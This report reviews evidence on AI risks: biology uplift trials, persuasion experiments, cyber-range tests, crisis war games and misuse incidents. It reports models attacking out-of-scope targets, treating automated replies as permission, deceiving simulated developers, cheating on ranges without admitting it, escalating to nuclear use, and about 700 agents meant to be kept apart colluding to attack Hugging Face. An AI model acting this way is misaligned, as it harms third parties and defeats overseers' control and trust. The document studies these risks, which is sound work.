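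Hong and colleagues afterwards fitted a statistical model to the data from all five tasks at once, allowing for differences in task difficulty and in people's skill. They estimated that AI help multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For someone with a 20% chance of succeeding with the internet alone, the chance with AI help would be about 28%, though anything from 15% to 52% is plausible. Under this model, the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%.

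This estimate deserves less weight than the main outcome because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the results. Still, other results also suggest that the AI helped. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and it successfully grew cells about six days sooner. A person who wanted to make a virus would have to succeed at every task, so a multiplier of 1.4 could in principle compound to almost 3 over three independent tasks. However, the estimate for the whole core sequence is only 1.32, and its interval also includes no effect. Overall, the AI most likely helped modestly.

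### Why good answers helped so little

The models in the laboratory trial included OpenAI's o3, which had outscored 94% of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Novices who used the models gained much less than that score would suggest. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) shows that a model's advantage isn't necessarily lost when a novice uses it. In that experiment, novices answered biology questions and did coding tasks on a computer, and access to AI models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. That is about three and a half times as accurate; the published figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds. The exception was a set of long-form virology tasks, on which the group without models scored slightly higher.

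Most of the gain people get from AI models in computer-based tasks seems to disappear when they work in a laboratory. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show what healthy cells look like and how to hold the equipment. The AI models also made mistakes that novices could not recognise, especially in assembling DNA, where the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Over the weeks, participants in the AI group became less convinced that the models helped, while the group without them increasingly believed they were missing something.

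This may partly reflect how people used the models. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a picture of a failed experiment might have been the best way to get help. But people who used the models more did not succeed more often at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have helped.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Their participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 became available only around the sixth week of the trial. No comparable laboratory trial with models released in 2026 appears to have been published, so the best public evidence on novices doing laboratory work is more than a year out of date.

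### Developers' own trials

Developers have publicly reported few trials with people. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven companies and listed one trial for Anthropic and none for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI. Anthropic gave two groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte, a consulting firm, marked the plans against detailed criteria. Removing the safeguards corrected one fault of the RAND study, but groups this small can reveal only large effects.

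According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), after this trial and other tests, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached one of its capability thresholds, and released it with stronger safeguards. A developer doesn't need a statistically significant result to act cautiously. If it waited for one with only ten people in a group, it might not act until the effect was very large.

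*Section 2*, an unofficial online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes two more trials that Anthropic ran for the model in 2026. In the first, people wrote virology protocols. Those who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for users of Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for users of the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In the second trial, on catastrophic scenarios, the judges found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

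The drop from 6.6 to 4.3 errors may be real, but people did worse with Opus 4.6 than with its predecessor. Either the newer model was less useful or differences of about one error could be due to chance. The comparison is also between models, so it doesn't show how much any of them helps people beyond what they could do with the internet alone.

Participants in these trials produce a document, so the trials test planning, as RAND's did, but not the laboratory work that most of Hong's novices failed to complete. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed Anthropic's later risk assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, urged the company to run larger evaluations with people and to commission independent assessments. Its review concerns how much the model helps expert researchers, because Anthropic already assumes that several of its models can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons.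 Large trials with experts are even harder to run because experts are harder to recruit than undergraduates.

### Is knowledge the barrier?

AI researchers concerned about biological weapons argue that ignorance has stopped people who had both money and intent. Mouton and colleagues give the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose attack with botulinum toxin failed because its members did not understand the bacterium. A patient expert might have corrected them, and anyone can consult a chatbot for that kind of help. Mouton and colleagues also cite an estimate that a university laboratory could recreate a virus similar to smallpox for as little as $100,000, which suggests that money is a smaller obstacle than it used to be, at least for people who already have a laboratory.

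Biosecurity experts reply that an attacker also has to want such a weapon, pay for it, obtain the materials, master the manual work and avoid police attention throughout. The historical record supports them. Of 209,706 terrorist attacks recorded over about fifty years, 36 used a biological weapon, or roughly one in 5,800. Most of these killed nobody, and the average was 0.25 deaths per attack.

The two groups are partly answering different questions. The expected number of successful attacks in a year is roughly the number of groups that want to carry one out, multiplied by the chance that such a group gets the materials and the chance that it then masters the work. If an AI model raises the last chance by 40%, the expected number of attacks also rises by 40%, however small the other factors are. A biosecurity expert can therefore be right that the danger remains small while an AI researcher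 is right that it has grown. Even a small chance of a pandemic may justify expensive precautions. But if one factor is practically zero, no amount of advice makes a difference.

Hong's results bear most directly on manual skill, and they give each group some support. More than half of the novices without AI grew cells successfully, a task that people had expected to require a teacher. This suggests hands-on skill is less of a barrier than biosecurity experts suppose, at least for some steps. But only nine of 153 people completed the core sequence, and access to a model did not clearly change that.

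The researchers also supplied a laboratory, materials and pay, so their trial removed several of the obstacles that biosecurity experts stress most. An untrained person without that support would presumably do worse. A determined group might do better, because it could work for longer than eight weeks, study at home and ask others for advice, all of which the trial's rules forbade. Trials with volunteers also can't measure how many people want to commit mass murder.

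Overall, the evidence supports the biosecurity experts' view about untrained people using models from mid-2025. The computer-based experiment shows that those models lowered the knowledge barrier, but other barriers still stopped almost everyone. The evidence is much weaker for newer models and for people who already have laboratory training.

### AI against champion debaters

Persuasion is far easier to study than weapons work because researchers can measure it directly. A conversation takes minutes and does little harm, so an experiment can include thousands of them, which makes its estimates more precise.

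*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. Several of the researchers work at UK AISI, which funded the project. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. They were not told whether the persuader was a person or an AI model. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

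The human opponents were unusually strong and included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policy positions, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The table shows how far each group of people shifted opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI shifted it. The figure for AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from the second experiment alone.

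| Human persuaders | Number | Shift produced (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for coaching and spent eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

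AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to similar message lengths and speeds. Without those limits, AI models wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters needed around 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limits, the number of factual claims in AI's average conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups, more claims went with more persuasion. Inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell which persuaders were making things up. This may be the study's most useful finding for anyone planning to deceive, because false claims can be generated as quickly as true ones.

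The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person, and canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased them by 6.6 pence. AI's effect was about three times as large, though very little money was at stake.

### From an experiment to a foreign campaign

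Everyone in the experiments had agreed to take part and was paid to read what the persuader wrote. A government that wants to sway voters abroad first has to get its messages past the checks that platforms make on accounts, and then hold the attention of people who can close the window at any time. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people who see a message usually varies much more than how persuasive it is, so reach can matter more than skill at persuasion.

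The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers surveyed many of the participants again, mostly about ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of the human persuaders had become too small to detect. The researchers measured donations after about four and a half months, and both effects on donations had also become too small to detect.

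Suppose a foreign government wants to move average opinion among ten million adults by one point on the 100-point scale. If each conversation shifts a person's opinion by 12.9 points, the government would need to reach about 775,000 people. If the shift has to last ten months, when 1.9 points per conversation remain, it would need to reach about 5.3 million, more than half of all adults. At the lower end of the interval, even a conversation with every adult would not be enough.

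Secrecy would be a much bigger obstacle than money. Paying 775,000 people for fourteen minutes each at the experiment's rate of £12 an hour would cost a little over £2 million, which most governments could afford. A campaign could save effort by waiting until the last days before a vote, when the effect would have little time to fade, and a close election may be decided by far less than a percentage point. But agreeing with a policy does not necessarily change how someone votes, and voters also hear from the other side, which can use the same AI models. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

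A campaign also doesn't have to work by argument. The fake recording before Slovakia's election involved no conversation, and an experiment on dialogue can't measure how well such a forgery works. Foreign campaigns may also be meant to spread confusion or distrust, which a rating of agreement with one policy would not measure.

A company that runs a popular chatbot has much less trouble reaching people. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that providers could sway a political contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A state with influence over such a company would already have an audience. Measuring a model's persuasiveness before release would not reveal whether someone later used their influence over the company.

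## Simulated cyberattacks and simulated international crises

A model can attempt a whole cyberattack by itself, so testing this ability requires no volunteers. Testers have the model attack a cyber range, an isolated imitation of a computer network, and measure how far the attack gets. Researchers also use simulations to study whether models show poor judgement in crises between states. In these studies, the model plays a government or advises one, and the researchers record whether it negotiates, threatens or attacks.

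### How a cyber range works

UK AISI first tested cyber skills by chatting with models. It then used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find a weakness in a system and retrieve hidden text. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that these challenges were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and poorly represented a defender's monitoring. Models were also getting good at them. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, but a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

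A real attack on a company links dozens of steps across several computers, and an attacker who can do most of them may still fail. To test the whole chain, UK AISI built a cyber range, a simulated corporate network, called "The Last Ones". The model has to get from initial reconnaissance to full control, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The attack has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, so testers can give partial credit instead of recording only success or failure, as *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains.

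The model works through a program called an agent, which passes the model's commands to a computer inside the range and returns the results. This repeats until the model finishes or reaches its usage limit. A long run produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the agent condenses the earlier part of the record during the run.

Testers set the budget in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Each run on "The Last Ones" could use up to 100 million. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit, so UK AISI expects that it would do better with more tokens, which an attacker with money could buy.

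UK AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on a separate set of shorter cyber tasks, because without the cap the newest models would succeed too often for it to compare them. In February 2026 it estimated from these tasks that the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had then beaten that trend. But only six tasks in the set would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tasks were too easy to show how far ahead of the trend the model was.

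### How little ten runs settle

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May UK AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

Ten runs of each version are too few to establish that the newer one was twice as good. If a model's true success rate is *p*, the standard error of its share of successes in ten runs is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/10), and the 95% interval contains every *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share. This gives 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10 and 31% to 83% for 6 in 10, so the intervals overlap by almost thirty percentage points. If the two versions were equally good and nine of their twenty runs succeeded, chance would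 split the successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time.

Other evidence does suggest the newer version was better. UK AISI has another range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment. The earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the part that imitates ordinary office computers and could not finish the range. The newer version finished in 3 of 10 attempts.

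Completion rates can also rise very quickly once a model gets most of the way, because small gains in reliability at each step have a large effect over a long chain. Suppose a model has the same chance of getting past each of 32 steps and cannot retry. It would finish 30% of its runs with a 96.3% chance at each step, and 60% with a 98.4% chance. Real steps differ in difficulty and models do retry, but this helps explain how a range can go from unsolved to routinely solved within months.

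### A range that was meant to last

UK AISI spent five months building a much harder range, "Zero Energy", and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. Unlike earlier ranges, "Zero Energy" has no planted route for the model to find, so the model has to discover a way in that the designers did not know about.

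Two OpenAI models had solved the cybersecurity simulation by December 2026. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. A technical fault cut short one more GPT-6 Astra run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

| Model | Range | Runs finished successfully | Approximate 95% interval |
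|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version (May) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version (May) | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

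A dozen runs are enough to show a difference this large. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had made only three attempts, the chance that all three failures in fifteen runs would be Sol's is 1 in 455 if it were as able as GPT-6.2 Astra. Runs have also become faster and cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At $168 each, a hundred runs would cost about $17,000, so expense needn't limit testers to ten.

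But an error in the network's set-up gave the models an advantage by letting them reach internal systems directly, although they still had no login details. The result therefore applies to an attacker who already has a foothold in the network, and it gives little evidence of how hard it would be to get one. UK AISI plans to test the next version from starting positions both inside and outside the network.

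Unplanned routes are a wider problem in this kind of test. UK AISI has checked models for cheating, which it defines as reaching a goal through unintended or unauthorised means. Every model it checked tried to cheat, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked. A completed run may therefore reflect a flaw in the range instead of skill at attacking networks. Someone has to read the record of the run to tell which, and this is harder when the range has no planned route.

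### What changes without live defenders

"The Last Ones" had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off security alarms. In a real company, each step carries some risk of detection. If that risk were 5% per step and independent between steps, an intruder would complete all 32 steps undetected only about 19% of the time. With a 10% risk, the figure would be about 3%. These risks are hypothetical, and an alarm only helps if someone responds in time, but the calculation shows how a model that always succeeds on an undefended range could usually fail against an alert security team. A model might also act more cautiously if there were signs that it was being monitored.

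"Zero Energy" had software that automatically detected and blocked some suspicious activity, but no security staff or AI system to investigate the alerts. UK AISI also switched off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation. The computers lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

In other respects the range may have been harder than real life, because it had no forgotten old machines and no employees to make mistakes. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought many live company networks might be less secure. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own, but he did not take the result as proof that AI can reliably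 break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. That seems about right. Because the range had few of the weaknesses that real networks accumulate, the result is still informative despite the lack of defenders, but that lack makes it impossible to estimate the share.

Results on real software are more mixed. Irregular, a company that tests models for dangerous cyber abilities, set GPT-6 Astra to attack realistic systems that sometimes had no known flaw. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at the easy, medium and hard levels, but most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any at the top level. Astra also found several previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Details of these flaws could help attackers until the software's makers fix them.

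OpenAI responded to the "Zero Energy" result by saying that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. This is a fair point about GPT-6.2 Astra, but it is less reassuring about the ability itself, because downloadable models tend to catch up. In 2026, UK AISI found that two recent downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The NCSC expects downloadable models comparable to Astra during 2027.

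### Attacks that nobody requested

On a range, testers tell the model to attack. UK AISI has also studied whether a model attacks targets it was told to leave alone. In September 2026, it published results for a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had rated "Critical" on its own cyber scale. UK AISI gave the model a security test with a limited scope, inside a full simulation, and switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

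GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Such attacks reach their victims through software the victims rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Both percentages would fit 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. With that many runs, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol, so a real difference would be likely, but its size would be very uncertain.

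These percentages reflect both propensity and ability, because a run counts only if the model chose to attack and then completed the attack. A model that tries in 30% of runs and always succeeds would get the same score as one that tries in 60% and succeeds half the time, although the second would be much more worrying to leave unsupervised. GPT-5.5's zero could mean that it was better behaved than Astra, less able, or both. UK AISI also found that Astra engaged more often in unsanctioned activity generally, including deceiving simulated software developers, so greater skill probably does not fully explain the difference.

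A model's tendencies depend heavily on its instructions. UK AISI rewrote Astra's instructions to specify that only certain listed parts of the local system were in scope, but Astra still occasionally carried out the full attack.

Astra often asked for permission first, which neither of the older models did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. A human supervisor would presumably have refused, so the automated reply may account for part of the 29.2%. But in some runs Astra wrote in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated, and it went ahead anyway. Companies that let agents work overnight may well use similar automated replies.

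UK AISI considers evaluation awareness the main limitation. If Astra noticed that the network was a simulation, it may have attacked because it expected no harm. It may also have held back because it suspected a test. Nobody can tell from the percentage which effect was larger. Based on the records and earlier cases, UK AISI judged it possible that the model would attempt such an attack outside a simulation. Agents had already acted against real organisations during tests that year, including one of UK AISI's own.

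In OpenAI's tests, by contrast, Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take unauthorised or destructive actions when browsing the web or doing office work on a computer. Both findings can be true, because a model that is careful with a customer's files may still be reckless in a hacking exercise. Calling one model "safer" than another is therefore nearly useless without naming the setting in which they were tested.

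A cyberattack that no person ordered could still look like the work of a foreign state. The victims' government would have to decide how to respond, perhaps within hours, and its officials might ask an AI model for advice.

### Models that play governments

Armed forces have long rehearsed decisions through war games, in which people play the leaders of states in an invented crisis. In the AI version, a model receives a written description of its country, its rivals and the events so far. It chooses an action from a list or proposes one of its own. A referee, which may be a set of rules or another model, determines the consequences and adds them to the description for the next turn. Researchers then score each choice by how much it escalates the conflict.

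*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early study of this kind. In each game, copies of a single model played eight invented countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to a nuclear strike. Games opened with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis. The researchers tested five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a "base" version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They ran ten games for each model in each opening situation.

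The score for an action ran from −2 for de-escalation through 12 for non-violent escalation to 60 for nuclear use. A country's total depends heavily on these weights, which someone else might reasonably have set differently. A single nuclear strike, for example, adds as much as five non-violent escalations. All five models escalated at least some of the time, in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to build up arms even from the neutral start. Nuclear strikes were rare. The base version of GPT-4 was the most prone to violence, which suggests that the later training helped. All five models are now long out of date, so the study is mainly useful for its design and as a starting point for later work.

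The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, published the Critical Foreign Policy Decisions benchmark in 2025. It tests the advice models give on single decisions, without a continuing game. Jensen and colleagues gave seven models 400 expert-written scenarios on military escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. They varied the countries named in the scenarios, which produced tens of thousands of answers.

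Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also often recommended less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. Swapping the country names is a good test for bias because everything else in the scenario stays the same, but it does not prove that the advice is wrong. The United States has more allies and more forces abroad than most countries, and a human adviser might also take that into account. Officials would still want to know that a model's advice depends on the name of their country.

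### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, used much newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of different models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and more than 300 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ, so a model could bluff. The simulation also sometimes made an action more severe than the model had chosen, to imitate accidents and confusion in war.

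In about 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, which a model chose deliberately in only one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a severe but lesser action, and an accident escalated it to all-out war. No model ever surrendered or made a real concession, however badly it was losing, though some reduced the level of violence. Payne also found that threats provoked a stronger response more often than they produced compliance, and that the models reasoned at length about what their opponents believed.

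Ninety-five per cent of 21 games is 20 games. By the same method as for the cyber ranges, the interval is about 77% to 99%, so nuclear use was clearly common in this game. But the interval accounts only for chance within Payne's set-up. The 21 games used three models and one set of rules, and different rules might have produced a very different figure.

The rules of a simulation can greatly affect how a model behaves. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a fixed end and won none of them, but it won three-quarters of the games with a deadline, often by escalating sharply near the end. Someone who had tested it only in open-ended games would have called it restrained, perhaps even too passive.

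### Models compared with human players

The 95% figure would be easier to interpret if people had also played Payne's games. Historical evidence suggests that they would have been more reluctant than the models to use nuclear weapons. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) examined records of American war games from the Cold War and found that the officials and experts who took part were generally unwilling to use nuclear weapons. But those games had different rules and scenarios from Payne's, so the comparison is only rough.

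*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts with OpenAI models of the time. The experts played in teams as advisers to the US president during an invented crisis with China. The researchers then gave the models the same scenario and options and asked them to respond as such a team would.

The models and the experts agreed to a considerable extent on the broad response but differed significantly on many individual actions. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, depending on the model and its instructions. Their choices also depended on whether they chose for the team directly or first wrote out a discussion among its members. These discussions were poor, and the advisers in them agreed with one another far too readily. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the models'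 choices.

That last finding is a problem for anyone who wants to use models as stand-ins for foreign leaders, because a simulated opponent is of little use if it makes the same decisions as a pacifist and as a sociopath. It also suggests that a model's choices in these games depend mostly on the model itself and the options available, and only slightly on the character it is assigned. However, the models in this study are old, and the newer ones Payne tested behaved differently from one another in recognisable ways.

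### From the game to a real crisis

Critics have several reasons to doubt that a model which launches missiles in a game would recommend doing so in reality. One is that the wording of a question can change the answer. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) had five models respond to a simulated crisis in their own words, without a list of actions, and compared the meaning of the answers. All five were inconsistent. For most of them, rephrasing the question without changing its meaning could alter the answer more than the randomness that developers normally build into a model's replies. A score based on one wording may therefore reflect that wording as much as the model.

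The games also leave out most of a government's decision-making. In reality a recommendation passes through advisers, lawyers, generals and allies, any of whom may object, and a leader can put off the decision or ask for more intelligence. Lamparth and colleagues' simulated advisers hardly disagreed, so they did not provide this check. A government that used a model as one source of advice among many would have protections that Payne's solitary leaders lacked, although those protections would be weaker if every adviser had consulted the same model.

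Simulated crises also have no real stakes. Human players face none either, so comparing models with people partly allows for this. But people still bring some fear of a real crisis and some sense of how colleagues will judge them afterwards, whereas a model may recognise a familiar kind of fiction and continue it. Rivera and colleagues suggested that models may pick up a tendency to escalate from writing on international relations, much of which analyses how conflicts grow. Payne's games also have winners, so a model that treats nuclear weapons as ordinary game moves may only be trying to win.

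The researchers mostly accept these limits and draw narrower conclusions from their work. Rivera and colleagues recommend caution before anyone lets models make military or diplomatic decisions, and unpredictable behaviour supports that recommendation whatever its cause. If a small change of wording can alter a model's advice, an official should not rely on it. This is a good argument against giving models authority, but it doesn't help predict what a particular model would recommend in a particular crisis. Jensen and colleagues want institutions to test models in their own field and adjust them before use, which requires only that the differences between models are real. Payne doesn't expect governments to hand nuclear decisions to a chatbot, but he argues that simulations can help analysts understand how models reason. For this, he says, researchers must calibrate the simulations against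 what they know of human reasoning, which still needs to be done for his own study.

Together, the studies support the fairly modest claim that models differ in how readily they escalate and that their choices can shift with details that should not matter much. They do not show that AI advice would make a real war more likely, because the models played the leaders instead of advising them. To study the effect of advice, researchers would need experiments in which officials make decisions with and without a model's help, much like the uplift trials for laboratory work.

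### Whether developers run such tests before release

No major developer appears to have published a crisis simulation as part of its pre-deployment evaluation of a general-purpose model. Academics and think tanks ran the studies above on models that were already public. Scale AI, which supplies data and testing services to AI developers and the US government, worked with CSIS on its benchmark, but this was a research project, not a condition for releasing a model. Together, the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind cover dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, but none appears to set a capability threshold for advice in an international crisis. Developers may run crisis simulations privately, particularly for military customers, and so may armed forces.

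A better explanation is that nobody has agreed what a good result would be in a simulated crisis. More restraint is not always safer, since a government that never responds to threats may invite an attack. An analyst who wants to rehearse against an aggressive opponent also needs a model that can play one. Cost can't be the main reason, because a set of 400 written scenarios can run automatically, and 21 games are few compared with the thousands of attempts in an automated red-teaming exercise.

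Consistency would be easier to test because the developer would not have to settle which foreign policy is right. A developer could check whether a model's advice changes when the question is rephrased, when the two sides swap names, or when an irrelevant deadline is added. The results would give officials who already consult ordinary chatbots some idea of how far to trust the replies.

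## Real misuse after release and accidents during testing

Case reports describe what people and models did outside the conditions that researchers chose for trials and simulations, so they can confirm that a threat is real and sometimes reveal one that no tester had considered. But a case becomes public only if somebody notices it and chooses to publish it. If a developer reports twice as many cases as last year, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have hired more investigators. Cases also have no comparison group, so they rarely show how well the same people would have done without AI.

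### A recording before an election

The effect of a fake recording on an election is hard to measure afterwards, as Slovakia's 2023 election shows. The recording, about vote-rigging, targeted Michal Šimečka, the leader of Progressive Slovakia. It spread two days before the vote, when a legal ban on campaigning made it awkward to rebut. Progressive Slovakia had been close to the lead in the polls but won 18% of the vote, against 23% for Robert Fico's party, Smer. Some commentators concluded that the recording had decided the election.

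The polls are weak evidence that the recording affected the result. On election night the main exit polls also put Progressive Slovakia ahead, although the people who answered them had already voted and had had two days to hear the recording. Something else probably made those polls wrong, and the same error could explain much of the gap between the earlier polls and the result. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik, who studied the case in 2024, argued that the attention to AI had distracted people from older problems, such as politicians who spread false claims themselves. To measure the recording's effect, researchers would need to know who heard it, who believed it and how those people would otherwise have voted, and nobody appears to have collected that information in time.

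### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed with high confidence was working for the Chinese state. The group used Claude against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people made four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented login details, which hindered the attackers.

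Security researchers criticised how little of this they could check. Anthropic named no victims, did not explain publicly why it blamed China, and released none of the technical traces that defenders normally use to find out whether the same intruder has entered their own systems. It also had to correct a figure meant to show that the attack was too fast for any human team, from thousands of requests per second to thousands in total, often several per second.

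Anthropic may have had good reasons for secrecy, since victims often want privacy and attackers can learn from any explanation of how they were caught. The campaign very probably took place. The 80 to 90% figure deserves less weight, because it measures a share of the steps rather than uplift. The people who choose the targets and decide what to steal may make only five decisions and still matter most. Nobody knows how far the group would have got with its usual tools. The general claim has become easier to believe since then, because newer models have completed entire simulated attacks on their own.

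### Misuse in 2026, and what testers had expected

A threat report that OpenAI published in February 2026 describes covert operations in which ChatGPT played only a small part. A user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on the operations, which targeted critics of the Chinese government. The status reports described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and OpenAI matched some episodes to material already online. The user had also asked for a plan to discredit Japan's incoming prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the operation went ahead anyway.

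In the same month, Google's threat researchers reported that state-backed groups had used its Gemini models for research, translation, deceptive messages and code, but that none had gained a breakthrough ability. Much more capable models have come out since.

These cases look a lot like the malware and political deception that OpenAI's testers had expected from GPT-2 and GPT-3. The testers seem to have correctly predicted what malicious people want, but expected models to be good enough to provide it too soon. Since misuse can come later than testers expect, the lack of a public case in which AI helped someone carry out a biological attack is only mildly reassuring.

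Cases of AI helping with physical attacks are rarer and hard to interpret. Police in Las Vegas said in January 2025 that a soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the answers contained information already available on the internet. Even if both statements are true, they don't show whether he would have managed the attack without ChatGPT.

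### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious incidents of 2026 involved no malicious user. In July, while OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of several models with their safeguards reduced, the models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These counts are approximate because METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading.

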